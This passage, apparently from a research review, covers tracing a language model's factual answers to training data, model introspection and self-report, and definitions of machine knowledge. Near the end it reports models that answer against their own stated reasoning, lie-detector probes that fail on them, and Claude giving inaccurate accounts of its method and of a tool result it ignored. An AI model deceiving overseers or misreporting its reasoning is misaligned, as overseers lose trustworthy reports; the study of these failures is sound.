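Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They compared TrackStar with BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight, and uses no information about the model. They also tested Gecko, a neural search tool that compares texts by meaning.

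One measure of success was how high a method ranked the first passage that entails the fact. The researchers calculated 1/rank for each fact and averaged the results to get the mean reciprocal rank. If the first entailing passages for three facts are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58.

The other measure was whether the passages changed the model's answer. Retraining the model without each passage would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this for each of the top ten passages, starting from the same finished model each time, and averaged the results.

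| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with an entailing passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without the Hessian correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without the correction or scaling | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |

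BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that supports the fact, but TrackStar was much better at finding text that makes the model more likely to state it. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, less than the 0.90 points for the sentences TrackStar chose.

However, the one-step measure favours TrackStar. A training step moves the weights according to the passage's gradient, and TrackStar selects passages whose gradients resemble the answer's, so a step on them tends to raise the answer's probability almost by definition. The measure also shows what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what the model learned from it during training. It is less sensitive for facts the model already has. In the Wikipedia test, a step on TrackStar's sentences raised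 the right answer's probability by 1.42 points when the model had got the fact wrong, but by 0.69 when it had got it right.

The passages TrackStar ranked highest entailed the fact more often for larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models depend more on text that states the facts. Their largest model answered only 32.4% of the questions in the full data set correctly, so a current model's answers may depend on passages that entail the fact more often than these results indicate.

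### A right answer and the wrong Alemayehu

The passages that TrackStar finds can suggest how the model reached an answer. Given "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of:", the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". Neither of the two most influential passages mentions Shumye. The first was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political science professor in California who writes about Ethiopia, and the second was a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title.

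Chang and colleagues suggest that in cases like this, the model doesn't know about the person and guesses from an association between names and nationalities. If so, the answer comes from a heuristic and happens to be right. But the test included only facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least one C4 passage, so the model may have read a passage that mentions both Shumye and Addis Ababa, and TrackStar could have ranked it too low. To find out, one would have to retrain the model without the pages about other people called Alemayehu and see whether the answer changed.

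Other top passages suggest different ways of reaching an answer, and some suggest nothing at all.

| Prompt and answer | Most influential passage | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lars Johansson speaks: Swedish | A family record of Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 | Heuristic based on the name |
| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | A page saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | Pattern for this kind of question |
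| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language: Dutch | A record of his birth in Amsterdam | Inference from another fact about him |
| Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in: Germany | Details of a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra | Association, or a fact learned too early to leave a strong gradient |
| Cadillac was formed in: Detroit | A podcast page about comics and films | Probably noise |

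For facts whose subject and answer appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages entailed the fact. Roughly another 40% matched at least part of the subject's or the answer's name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts, which would fit a model that relies more on heuristics when it has had little chance to learn the fact.

### What was behind the wrong answers?

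The same method can show whether a false answer came from false text. Chang and colleagues searched for the passages that most influenced the model's answers to the 1,592 questions it got wrong. For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten passages entailed the answer. In these cases, the model could have correctly recalled a falsehood from its training data.

In many of these cases, though, the answer was acceptable. The model said Ricky Gervais works as an actor, while the answer key listed "comedian", and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. Before publishing these questions, the researchers removed the clearly ambiguous ones and those the model had not really answered, which left only 966.

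Only 7.1% of the passages retrieved for the wrong answers entailed those answers. Far more were partial matches, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information. For example, the model answered "English" instead of "French" when asked for the language of *Présent*. One of the most influential passages was a web page that repeated a notice about entries being available only in English and other languages. The page doesn't mention *Présent*, but it may have made "English" a more likely answer to questions about language.

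The 7.1% may be too low. A separate language model labeled the passages as entailing or not, and researchers checked its labels by hand. About 13% of the passages it labeled entailing were not, and about 11% of those it labeled not entailing were. If the same error rates applied to the wrong answers, about 16% of the passages would be entailing. More than half of the labeling mistakes were borderline cases, in which a passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it. Most of the influential passages would still not entail the wrong answer, so false text in the training data seems to explain only a minority of these errors.

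### Remembering a fact and working out an answer

If influence methods detect something about how a model reached an answer, they should give different results for facts and calculations. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line, and ranked 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data by influence.

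For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain the answer to at least one step, but in documents that ranked outside the top 500.

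The influential documents for the slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or in code. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, while each factual question mostly had its own influential documents. This fits the idea that the models had learned a general method for calculating slopes but learned each fact separately. It also supports the suspicion that the model may have worked out the result of a line of arithmetic even when OLMoTrace finds that line word for word in the training data.

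Some of the documents containing the factual answers were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the English words of the answer would have missed them.

The factual questions for which Ruis and colleagues found no document containing the answer are harder to interpret. They searched only a sample of the training data, so the relevant document may not have been in it. The larger model's questions were also more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, so its lower percentage doesn't show that larger models depend less on documents that contain the answer. They also ignored any influence from the models' later training.

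To check the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a smaller set used for later training and retrained a model. Its accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This shows that the scores can identify documents useful for general performance on these tasks, but it does not show that removing a particular document would make the model lose a particular fact.

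### Removing facts and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this for facts directly. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type, with 356 million parameters, on two collections of text: English Wikipedia and Common Corpus, which contains public-domain and openly licensed documents. The experiment had five steps:

1. They tested the model on facts from BEAR, a benchmark that gives three phrasings of each fact and between 5 and 60 possible answers. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings.
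2. They kept only facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least ten sentences of the training text.
3. For every learned fact, they removed all the sentences that named both the subject and the answer. They also removed sentences that named only one of them, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. Removing every mention of a name like "France" would have changed the training text too much.
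4. They trained a second model on the remaining text and repeated the test.
5. For facts that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence methods would pick out the sentences that named both the subject and the answer.

| | Wikipedia | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 3,221 | 601 |
| Right in the first model | 659 | 113 |
| Of these, still right after the removal | 398 | 61 |
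| Of these, wrong after the removal | 261 | 52 |
| Wrong in the first model but right after the removal | 158 | 30 |
| Sentences removed | 2.35 million (1.2%) | 0.89 million (0.6%) |

On Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. This is a net change, since the second model lost 261 facts and gained 158. Sindlinger and colleagues think it gained some because the removal weakened a competing answer. For example, with most mentions of "Warsaw" gone, the model could answer "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic.

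The second model still got 398 facts right without the removed sentences, and these are the most relevant to whether an answer rests on a learned fact. By the usual tests, the first model had learned them. Each subject and answer had appeared together at least ten times in its training data, and it gave the right answer for three different phrasings. But if a subject's name appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, the second model's training data should have contained almost nothing about that subject.

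Some of these answers probably came from heuristics. Random guessing can't explain them, because it would get all three phrasings right only about 0.04% of the time. But the filter may also have missed text that supported the fact, since a person or place can go by many names, so we can't conclude that 60% of the first model's right answers were heuristic. Still, the experiment shows that answering all three phrasings correctly is weak evidence that the model needed a sentence linking the subject to the answer.

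### Did influence find the missing sentences?

The removed text probably mattered for the facts that the second model lost, so a perfect influence method should rank many of the removed sentences highly. Sindlinger and colleagues added the relevant sentences for each fact to a sample of 5 million others and examined the ten highest-scoring sentences. At most 26% of these sentences on Wikipedia, and at most 35% on Common Corpus, named both the subject and the answer.

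These results are still far better than chance. If 100 of the 5 million sentences named both the subject and the answer, a random choice would find one only 0.002% of the time. The scoring was also strict, because sentences that named only the subject or only the answer did not count as successes, even though the researchers had removed many of them. Facts still seem harder to trace, since the same methods did much better on one of the study's grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern.

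TrackStar gave the best results on facts, closely followed by K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian from each layer's inputs and gradients. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only the subject or only the answer, and 19% named both. Other highly ranked sentences contained the right relation but the wrong answer, such as one about another country's capital.

Some of these sentences may have helped the model by making certain answers more likely in general. Others may have ranked highly because of the method. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all the gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a large weight in a very short text. Scaling kept long, irrelevant passages from dominating Chang and colleagues' results, but it seems to make short ones rank too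 highly.

BM25 did worse than the influence methods on these facts, although it had been better at finding entailing passages in Chang and colleagues' test. The difference comes from the ranking method, which compared each sentence's score for a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", with its score for a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". The two statements differ only in the name of the country, so BM25 gave similar scores to all sentences that mentioned France. It improved considerably when the researchers used only the true statement. The influence methods did about as well on facts without the false statement, which is useful because a user tracing an answer may not know which alternative is false.

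Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each one only once. The order of the training text also differed between the two models. Some facts could have been lost or gained by chance, and repeated training runs would show how many.

### Right answers without a matching sentence

Other retraining studies, reviewed by Sindlinger and colleagues, also found that models can give the right answer without training text that links it to the subject. Two 2026 studies, one by Nadkarni and colleagues and one by Cohen and colleagues, showed that models learn fewer facts about people and things whose names researchers remove or anonymise in the training text. But Nadkarni and colleagues found that removing only the sentences that name both the subject and the answer just partly reduced this learning.

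Christoph and colleagues reported in 2025 that models got some facts right even though a search of the training text found no sentence naming both the subject and the answer. They suggested that the models may have preferred certain answers in general or applied what they had learned from related facts. A general preference would be a heuristic. Applying related facts could resemble the van Scheltema case, where the model may have inferred that he spoke Dutch from his birth in Amsterdam. Such an inference uses a real fact about the subject, even if no training document states the answer.

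Zhang, Li and Wu found in 2024 that models tend to learn which names occur together more readily than how they are related. Thousands of sentences could mention both Obama and Chicago without teaching a model whether he was born there. Finding training sentences that contain both names therefore can't show that the model learned how they are related, even if those sentences influenced its answer.

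### Planting facts with a known source

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding facts to the training data. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues did this in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They found facts that the language model mT5 did not know, then trained it on sentences that stated them. If the model got a fact right only after this training, it had probably learned it from those sentences. The researchers then tested whether different methods could find those sentences.

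On real facts, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776, while TracIn, an earlier gradient method than TrackStar, reached 0.624 at best. TracIn compares gradients from several points in training and adds up the results. The model might already have partly learned some of the facts from its original training. It would then have had less to learn from the planted sentences, so their gradients would have been weak. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation.

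They avoided it in a second test by inventing 5,000 things with names like "entity-4" and connecting them at random. "Entity-4" could also appear as "IV-entity", so a keyword search could not rely on the name. TracIn's mean reciprocal rank was a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.877 for BM25. On average, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten sentences were true sources, compared with 52.0% for BM25. Gradients can therefore identify the source of a fact very accurately when the fact is completely new to the model.

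This was an easier task than searching a real training set, because TracIn only had to rank the true sources against up to 300 other examples. When Chang and colleagues tested another gradient method, TRAK, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 alternatives for each fact to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Good results on a small selection are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a full training set.

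Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, planted longer documents in newer models. They further trained nine open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions of them. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and tested whether different methods could identify the source of each answer. The study compared ordinary text search with methods that also use the model's hidden states, but it did not include influence functions.

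The collection included near-copies that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. These are useful because a method that only matches topics will often choose them. For plainly worded questions, the best text search had a true source in its top ten 55.7% of the time. A ranking model trained on examples from other articles raised this to 77.2%. When the questions referred to their subject indirectly, the figures fell to 12.0% for the text search and 17.7% for the ranking model.

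Even the better ranking model doesn't show that a document caused an answer, as its developers acknowledge. It learned to match answers with the articles that support them, which it could do without detecting how the target model produced the answer. The test also treated the article behind each question as the source of the answer, but the target model may not have used that article if it guessed.

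Researchers could test recall and guessing more directly with a planted collection of articles. They could train two copies of a model, each on a different half of the articles, and ask both copies about all of them. If a copy correctly answered a question about an article it had never seen, the answer would have to come from a heuristic or a guess. Researchers could then use these answers as labelled examples to test both influence methods and probes, without relying on a subject's fame to decide which answers the model had recalled.

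## Can the model itself say where its answer came from?

A model cannot reliably say where its answer came from. When asked, it will usually give a plausible reply, but it produces that reply by predicting text, and the reply need not match how it reached the answer. A model's stated confidence is some evidence of whether an answer is right, but its account of how it reached the answer can be wrong even when the answer is correct. Some models can occasionally report what is active in their hidden states, although researchers dispute what this shows. There seems to be no published test of whether any of these reports can be used to distinguish a recalled fact from a guess.

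### How confident is the model?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and it remained moderately well calibrated on questions unlike those in its training.

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked how often they were right. In other domains, it tracked only how consistent their answers were, meaning how strongly they favoured one option. The models learned to track consistency before they learned to track accuracy, and only the ability to track consistency carried over to new data sets.

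A model's report of how consistent its answers are can help expose guesses, which tend to change when the question is repeated. It helps little when the model relies on a stable heuristic or always gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. Yax and colleagues likewise conclude that calibration training may not teach models to detect their confident errors.

Models are also poor judges of their general abilities. In quick experiments for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on an index of AI capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, a lower-tier model, gave similar estimates. Models barely revised their views of themselves even when they could use the web and write code to test their abilities.

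### Doubt that stays inside the model

A model can process an invented event differently from a real one without expressing any doubt about it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of classical Chinese and gave it no further training as an assistant. They then measured its perplexity on 92 historical prompts of each of three kinds:

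perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

A perplexity of 31 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens at each step.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | The general Huo Qubing marches from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented event | An emperor orders the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
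| Real event with an invented detail | The poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

The model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, but its writing did not show the difference. Given a prompt in which the explorer Zhang Qian returns from India with the art of flying, the model wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased. In a separate count, phrases of doubt such as "not known" appeared in 3.5% of responses to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of responses to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher figure to a convention of the training texts, in which officials politely profess ignorance before giving a detailed answer. They call the difference suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run.

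They also tested seven small English and Japanese models, bringing the total to eight. Six of the eight had higher perplexity for invented history, but none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL, for example, gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion.

The perplexity gap may be due more to familiar wording than to facts. The phrase about Huo Qubing marching from Longxi appears 40 times in the training text, while the one about conquering the Arab Empire never appears. The models are also far smaller than current ones. Still, the study suggests that models need training to express doubt. This fits the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default in a chat but, outside a chat, will name a sport for an invented person. Later training can also discourage models from expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the human preference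 data used to train assistants is biased against hedged text.

### How did the model reach the answer?

Arithmetic is a clear test of whether a model can accurately describe its own method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results together gave 95.

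When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Its answer was right and that method would work, but the graph showed a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned to do addition separately.

The same could happen with facts. People in training text often say that they read or remember something, so a model could learn to say this about a guess as easily as about a recalled fact. An accurate-sounding account of where an answer came from is therefore weak evidence unless it changes when the underlying process changes.

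### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' reports depend on their hidden states in this way. The method, *concept injection*, uses steering to plant a known concept:

1. The researcher records the model's hidden state just before it responds to "Tell me about bread".
2. Subtracting the average state for the same request about other words leaves a direction that represents "bread".
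3. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject a thought into its network, and asks whether it notices one.
4. While the model processes the question and responds, the researcher adds the "bread" direction to its hidden states.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought before naming the concept, named it correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models then tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injected directions didn't make it more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain the result.

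Failures were much more common. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. It also detected random directions in nine of 100 trials at a higher strength, and named apparently arbitrary words as their content. Lindsey suspects that the model invented these words. Even in successful trials, the experiment confirms only that the model detected and named the concept. Any further description, such as a claim that the thought felt intense, may be made up.

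### Did the model mean to say it?

A second experiment is closer to a test of whether a model can tell where its answer came from. The researcher asks the model to read a sentence and say the first word that comes to mind, but fills in the model's response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that word, the model usually says it was an accident.

Lindsey then injected "bread" into the hidden states for the sentence before the filled-in response. This made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the response, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier hidden states to judge whether it intended a word.

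This would not separate recall from guessing. Whether a model recalls "Sweden" or guesses it, its hidden states will favour "Sweden" before it writes the word, so it could correctly accept either answer as its own. Asking the model whether it knows the subject has a different problem, because its reply might not depend on whether it retrieved the fact in question. Lindsey notes that, in the earlier work on Claude, the mechanism for recognising a name appeared to operate separately from the ones that retrieve facts about it.

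### Is this introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must require information that isn't available from the input. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their hidden states from changes to the text they had read. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting that it was internal. In another kind of test, models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, and classifiers given only the input did just as well.

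Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a similar standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A model introspects only if its process for learning about itself is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a model that infers from someone's fame that it probably knows their birthplace is not introspecting, since an outsider could make the same inference from Wikipedia page views.

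Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of work on concept injection, repeated existing experiments on many models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The review, published on 4 December 2026, calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, though it does not rule introspection out. The companies that own the most promising models don't give outsiders the access needed to run these tests, and Shiller argues that it is up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

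### Training a second model to describe hidden states

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account and train another network to put its hidden states into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two modified copies of the model they were studying. One, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction:

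loss = average of (distance between h and the rebuilt state)²

variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always predicting the average state)

If the loss is a quarter of the loss from predicting the average state, the variance explained is 0.75. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. They started from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text preceding each hidden state, which helped keep the descriptions readable.

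In one case, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. The method thus helped reveal a source that Claude's answer didn't disclose, although the choice was between a calculation and a tool, not between recall and a guess.

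### Invented details in the descriptions

The training loss does not require a description to be true. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion with another method.

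In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model compared each claim in the autoencoders' descriptions with the original text, and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of them. For a passage giving the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a similar autoencoder that they trained produced a description with three different invented names. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about a real name but got the name wrong.

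These percentages measure whether the text supports a description's claims, so they overstate the problem if a description correctly reports something the model inferred but the text doesn't mention. The two studies also disagree about the effect of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, whereas Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved in the three models they retrained. Lek and colleagues also developed a training method that limits the increase.

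Factual recall is a further difficulty because the verbaliser is a copy of the model and has learned the same facts. If it describes a hidden state for Astrid Lindgren as being about a Swedish author, "Swedish" might come from the hidden state or from the verbaliser's own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer things that the hidden state does not contain.

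### The J-lens

The J-lens, or Jacobian lens, produces a list of words instead of a description. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate J, the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the model's final hidden states at the same and later tokens, using 1,000 prompts. They then apply it to a hidden state h:

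word scores = W × normalised(J × h)

The model uses the table W to turn its final hidden state into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those that h makes the model more disposed to say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate this general disposition from the effect of any one context.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Claude also seems to draw on these patterns when asked what it is thinking about. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" changed which sport it reported having in mind.

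The J-lens can't invent sentences, but it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss many names of people and places. Its output is also mostly uninterpretable for roughly the first third of the layers, and earlier experiments found that models begin to enrich a subject's name with related information in the early layers.

A more basic limit is that, according to Anthropic, recalling simple facts does not involve these patterns. Replacing "France" with "China" in them changed Claude's answer about the capital from Paris to Beijing, so they can determine which country's facts Claude retrieves. But the retrieval itself may happen elsewhere. If so, the processing that would distinguish recall from a guess may be among the things Claude is least able to report.

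### How could one test these methods on recall?

The closest existing test may be one in which Lek and colleagues gave a language model only an autoencoder's description and asked it to predict whether the model under study would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The four released autoencoders achieved a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.84, so their descriptions contain information about whether a model will decline. But predicting that a model will answer does not show that the answer rests on a learned fact, because a model that guesses confidently also answers.

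A direct test could use prompts like those that Saynova and colleagues sorted into recall, heuristics and guesses, but with equally famous subjects in each group. A judge would try to identify each prompt's group from only the model's own account, the autoencoder's description or the J-lens word list.

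## What may one conclude about what the model knows?

The experiments described so far can support narrow claims, for example that an answer depended on the subject's name, or that a probe can distinguish true statements about cities from false ones. Whether such evidence shows that a model *knows* something depends on the definition of knowledge, and the main definitions differ on whether answers that come from heuristics count. A signal that a probe can read may not be a belief, and a failed search for a signal is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. A model that answers one phrasing of a question correctly may get another wrong, and an answer that it did not recall may still be well founded.

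### Five definitions of knowledge

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models, most of which build on belief. In the simplest sense, a model believes a statement if it is highly confident in it compared with the alternatives, for example, in "Sweden" compared with other countries.

| Definition | The model knows a statement if | Evidence needed |
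|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is true, the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and the model believes nothing that contradicts it | High confidence in the statement and in a large sample of its consequences |
| Justified true belief | It is true, the model believes it, and the belief has a justification | A training document that clearly states it, or sound reasoning from established facts |
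| Knowledge as a basic notion | It is in the model's store of knowledge | A component that holds what the model knows, which nobody had identified by 2024 |
| Intellectual virtue | It is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at the truth | A source that the model can tell is reliable, or signs of recall rather than guessing inside the model |
| Successful prediction | The model believes it, and this helps it get relevant related statements right | High confidence in the statement and in most of its relevant consequences |

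In a small test, Llama 3 8B met some of the definitions but not others. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition. Fierro and colleagues count it as having justified true belief because it gave a sound explanation when they asked for one. It also passes the prediction test, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for almost every mammal.

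They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% in favour, and 57% of computer scientists agreed with it. The justification definition was supported by 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Both definitions depend on how the model reached its answer, so a test of accuracy alone can't show that a model meets either one. Of the philosophers, 54% said language models don't currently know anything and 11% said they do, while the computer scientists were almost evenly split.

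### A right answer from a surname

Suppose a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the surname sounds Swedish, and does so confidently however the prompt is phrased.

By the true-belief definition, the model probably knows that Lindgren was born in Sweden. A Swedish birth implies that Lindgren was born in Europe and not in Denmark, and the surname would lead the model to those answers too. The model probably also knows it by the prediction definition, because believing it would help the model predict that Lindgren wrote in Swedish.

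By the virtue definition, the model probably doesn't know it. It would have given the same answer about a Lindgren born in Minnesota, so it was right partly by luck. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers could test this definition by distinguishing recall from guessing inside the model. Saynova and colleagues tried to make that distinction with PRISM.

Justification is harder to judge. No document about Lindgren's birth contributed to the answer, and the surname makes Sweden likely but doesn't establish it. But if someone asked for an explanation, the model might write a sound one that played no part in its answer, just as Claude described a method of addition it had not used. A test that accepts any sound explanation would credit the model with a justification it never relied on.

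The remaining definition does not settle whether the model knows where Lindgren was born. If the store of knowledge is whatever the model asserts, then the model does know, but a model that asserted a falsehood would also know that falsehood. If the store is a separate component, nobody can yet check its contents. Two researchers could therefore agree completely about how the model produced "Sweden" and still disagree about whether it knows the answer.

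### Does a readable signal show a belief?

Most of these definitions require belief, and researchers often look for beliefs with probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this approach by rebuilding Azaria and Mitchell's true-or-false probes on LLaMA 30B. A probe on the last layer, trained on other subjects, classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8%. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would have scored about 17%, so this one seems to have partly ignored it. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy to only 53–60%, depending on the layer.

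Adding more negated sentences might solve that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a more general problem would remain. Researchers have to train a probe on statements they can label with certainty. On such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and easy to check online. The probe may have learned any of these instead of truth, and the difference would appear only on disputed or obscure statements, where a reliable probe would be most useful.

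They also point out that a probe can be accurate without measuring what the model believes. Someone could predict share prices accurately by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions would depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they would not be his beliefs, because he buys shares based on the original tips. A probe could use a model's hidden states in the same way. In a real case of a misleading correlate, Cheang and colleagues found that the signal their probes detected mostly reflected recall rather than truth.

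Newer results address part of the objection. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction in Qwen3-32B to true and false statements about cities and translations, half of them negated. In 15 models, this direction separated new true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. Its scores also reversed as expected when the researchers negated claims that a fine-tuned model had learned to accept or reject. Negation alone is no longer a good reason to dismiss such probes. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that even probes that transfer well may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

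Harder tests still expose failures in lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applied eight published probes to 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models that say the opposite of what their written reasoning suggests they believe. Detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

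### What would count as a belief?

Models could still have beliefs. Some sceptics argue that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. A model might likewise track the truth because that improves its predictions.

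In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), they propose four standards for treating something inside a model as a belief. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it marks most statements correctly in areas where the model should have learned the facts.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results when a researcher negates, rewords or combines statements.
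- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

The negation results show why accuracy is not enough. Coherence is not enough either, as Levinstein and Herrmann found with a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It gives a probe pairs of statements, one with "not" and one without, and trains it to make this loss small:

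loss = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

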